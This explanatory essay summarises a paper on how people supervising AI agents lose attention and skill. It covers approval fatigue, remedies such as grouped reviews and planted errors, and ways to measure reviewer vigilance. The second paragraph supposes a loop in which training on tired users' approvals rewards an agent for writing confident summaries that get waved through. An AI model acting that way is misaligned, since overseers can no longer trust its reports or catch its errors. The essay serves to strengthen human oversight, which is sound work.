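Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that rules and warnings leave too much of the burden on users. Someone working with an AI agent has to pursue a task, follow the agent's many plans and actions, and approve risky steps, often faster than anyone could review them. After enough requests, users may stop paying attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that supervising agents weakens the skills needed to supervise them, much as Bainbridge feared for industrial operators.

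Mitchell and colleagues add a problem that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers can use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired users approve confident summaries without reading the details, training can reward the agent for writing more such summaries, and users then supervise the next version even less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it in a deployed system.

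Their remedies fall to developers and employers as well as users:

- Developers can let agents do routine work without approval, group related actions for review, and require an explicit check before a consequential step.
- Users can record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- Employers can schedule breaks and rotations, have staff regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding them for volume alone.
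- Someone who doesn't benefit from approving an action can review it.

Some of these proposals have more evidence than others. Recording a view first resembles Buçinca's forcing designs, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test the full package. Some of its parts also have opposing effects, because an explicit check adds work while grouping actions reduces interruptions. The plan depends on saving people's attention in routine cases so that they have more for important ones.

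One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act. They add that users already report trouble staying attentive, and they cite a study that recorded less brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this evidence directly measures whether people who supervise agents catch fewer errors over time, so the objection remains open.

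Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for shorter reviews and fewer disagreements with the agent as signs that a reviewer's attention is fading. But a reviewer who sensibly checks an agent less because it has improved would show the same signs. The researchers warn that employers could misuse such data to judge staff, and that people may learn to score well on these measures without reviewing more carefully.

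Another of their proposals, which avoids the ambiguity, is for an employer to plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors would find at least eight of ten planted ones about 93% of the time, while one who catches half would do so about 5% of the time. The employer would need to remove any planted errors the reviewer missed before they caused harm.

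Planted errors would also help to correct the misleading impression people form when they rarely check, because reviewers would learn about mistakes they had missed. Employers could withhold some warnings as well as plant wrong recommendations, to measure omission errors, which most of the other remedies don't address. The planted errors would have to resemble the errors agents make, since Beck's workers caught mistyped digits far more often than subtler mistakes.
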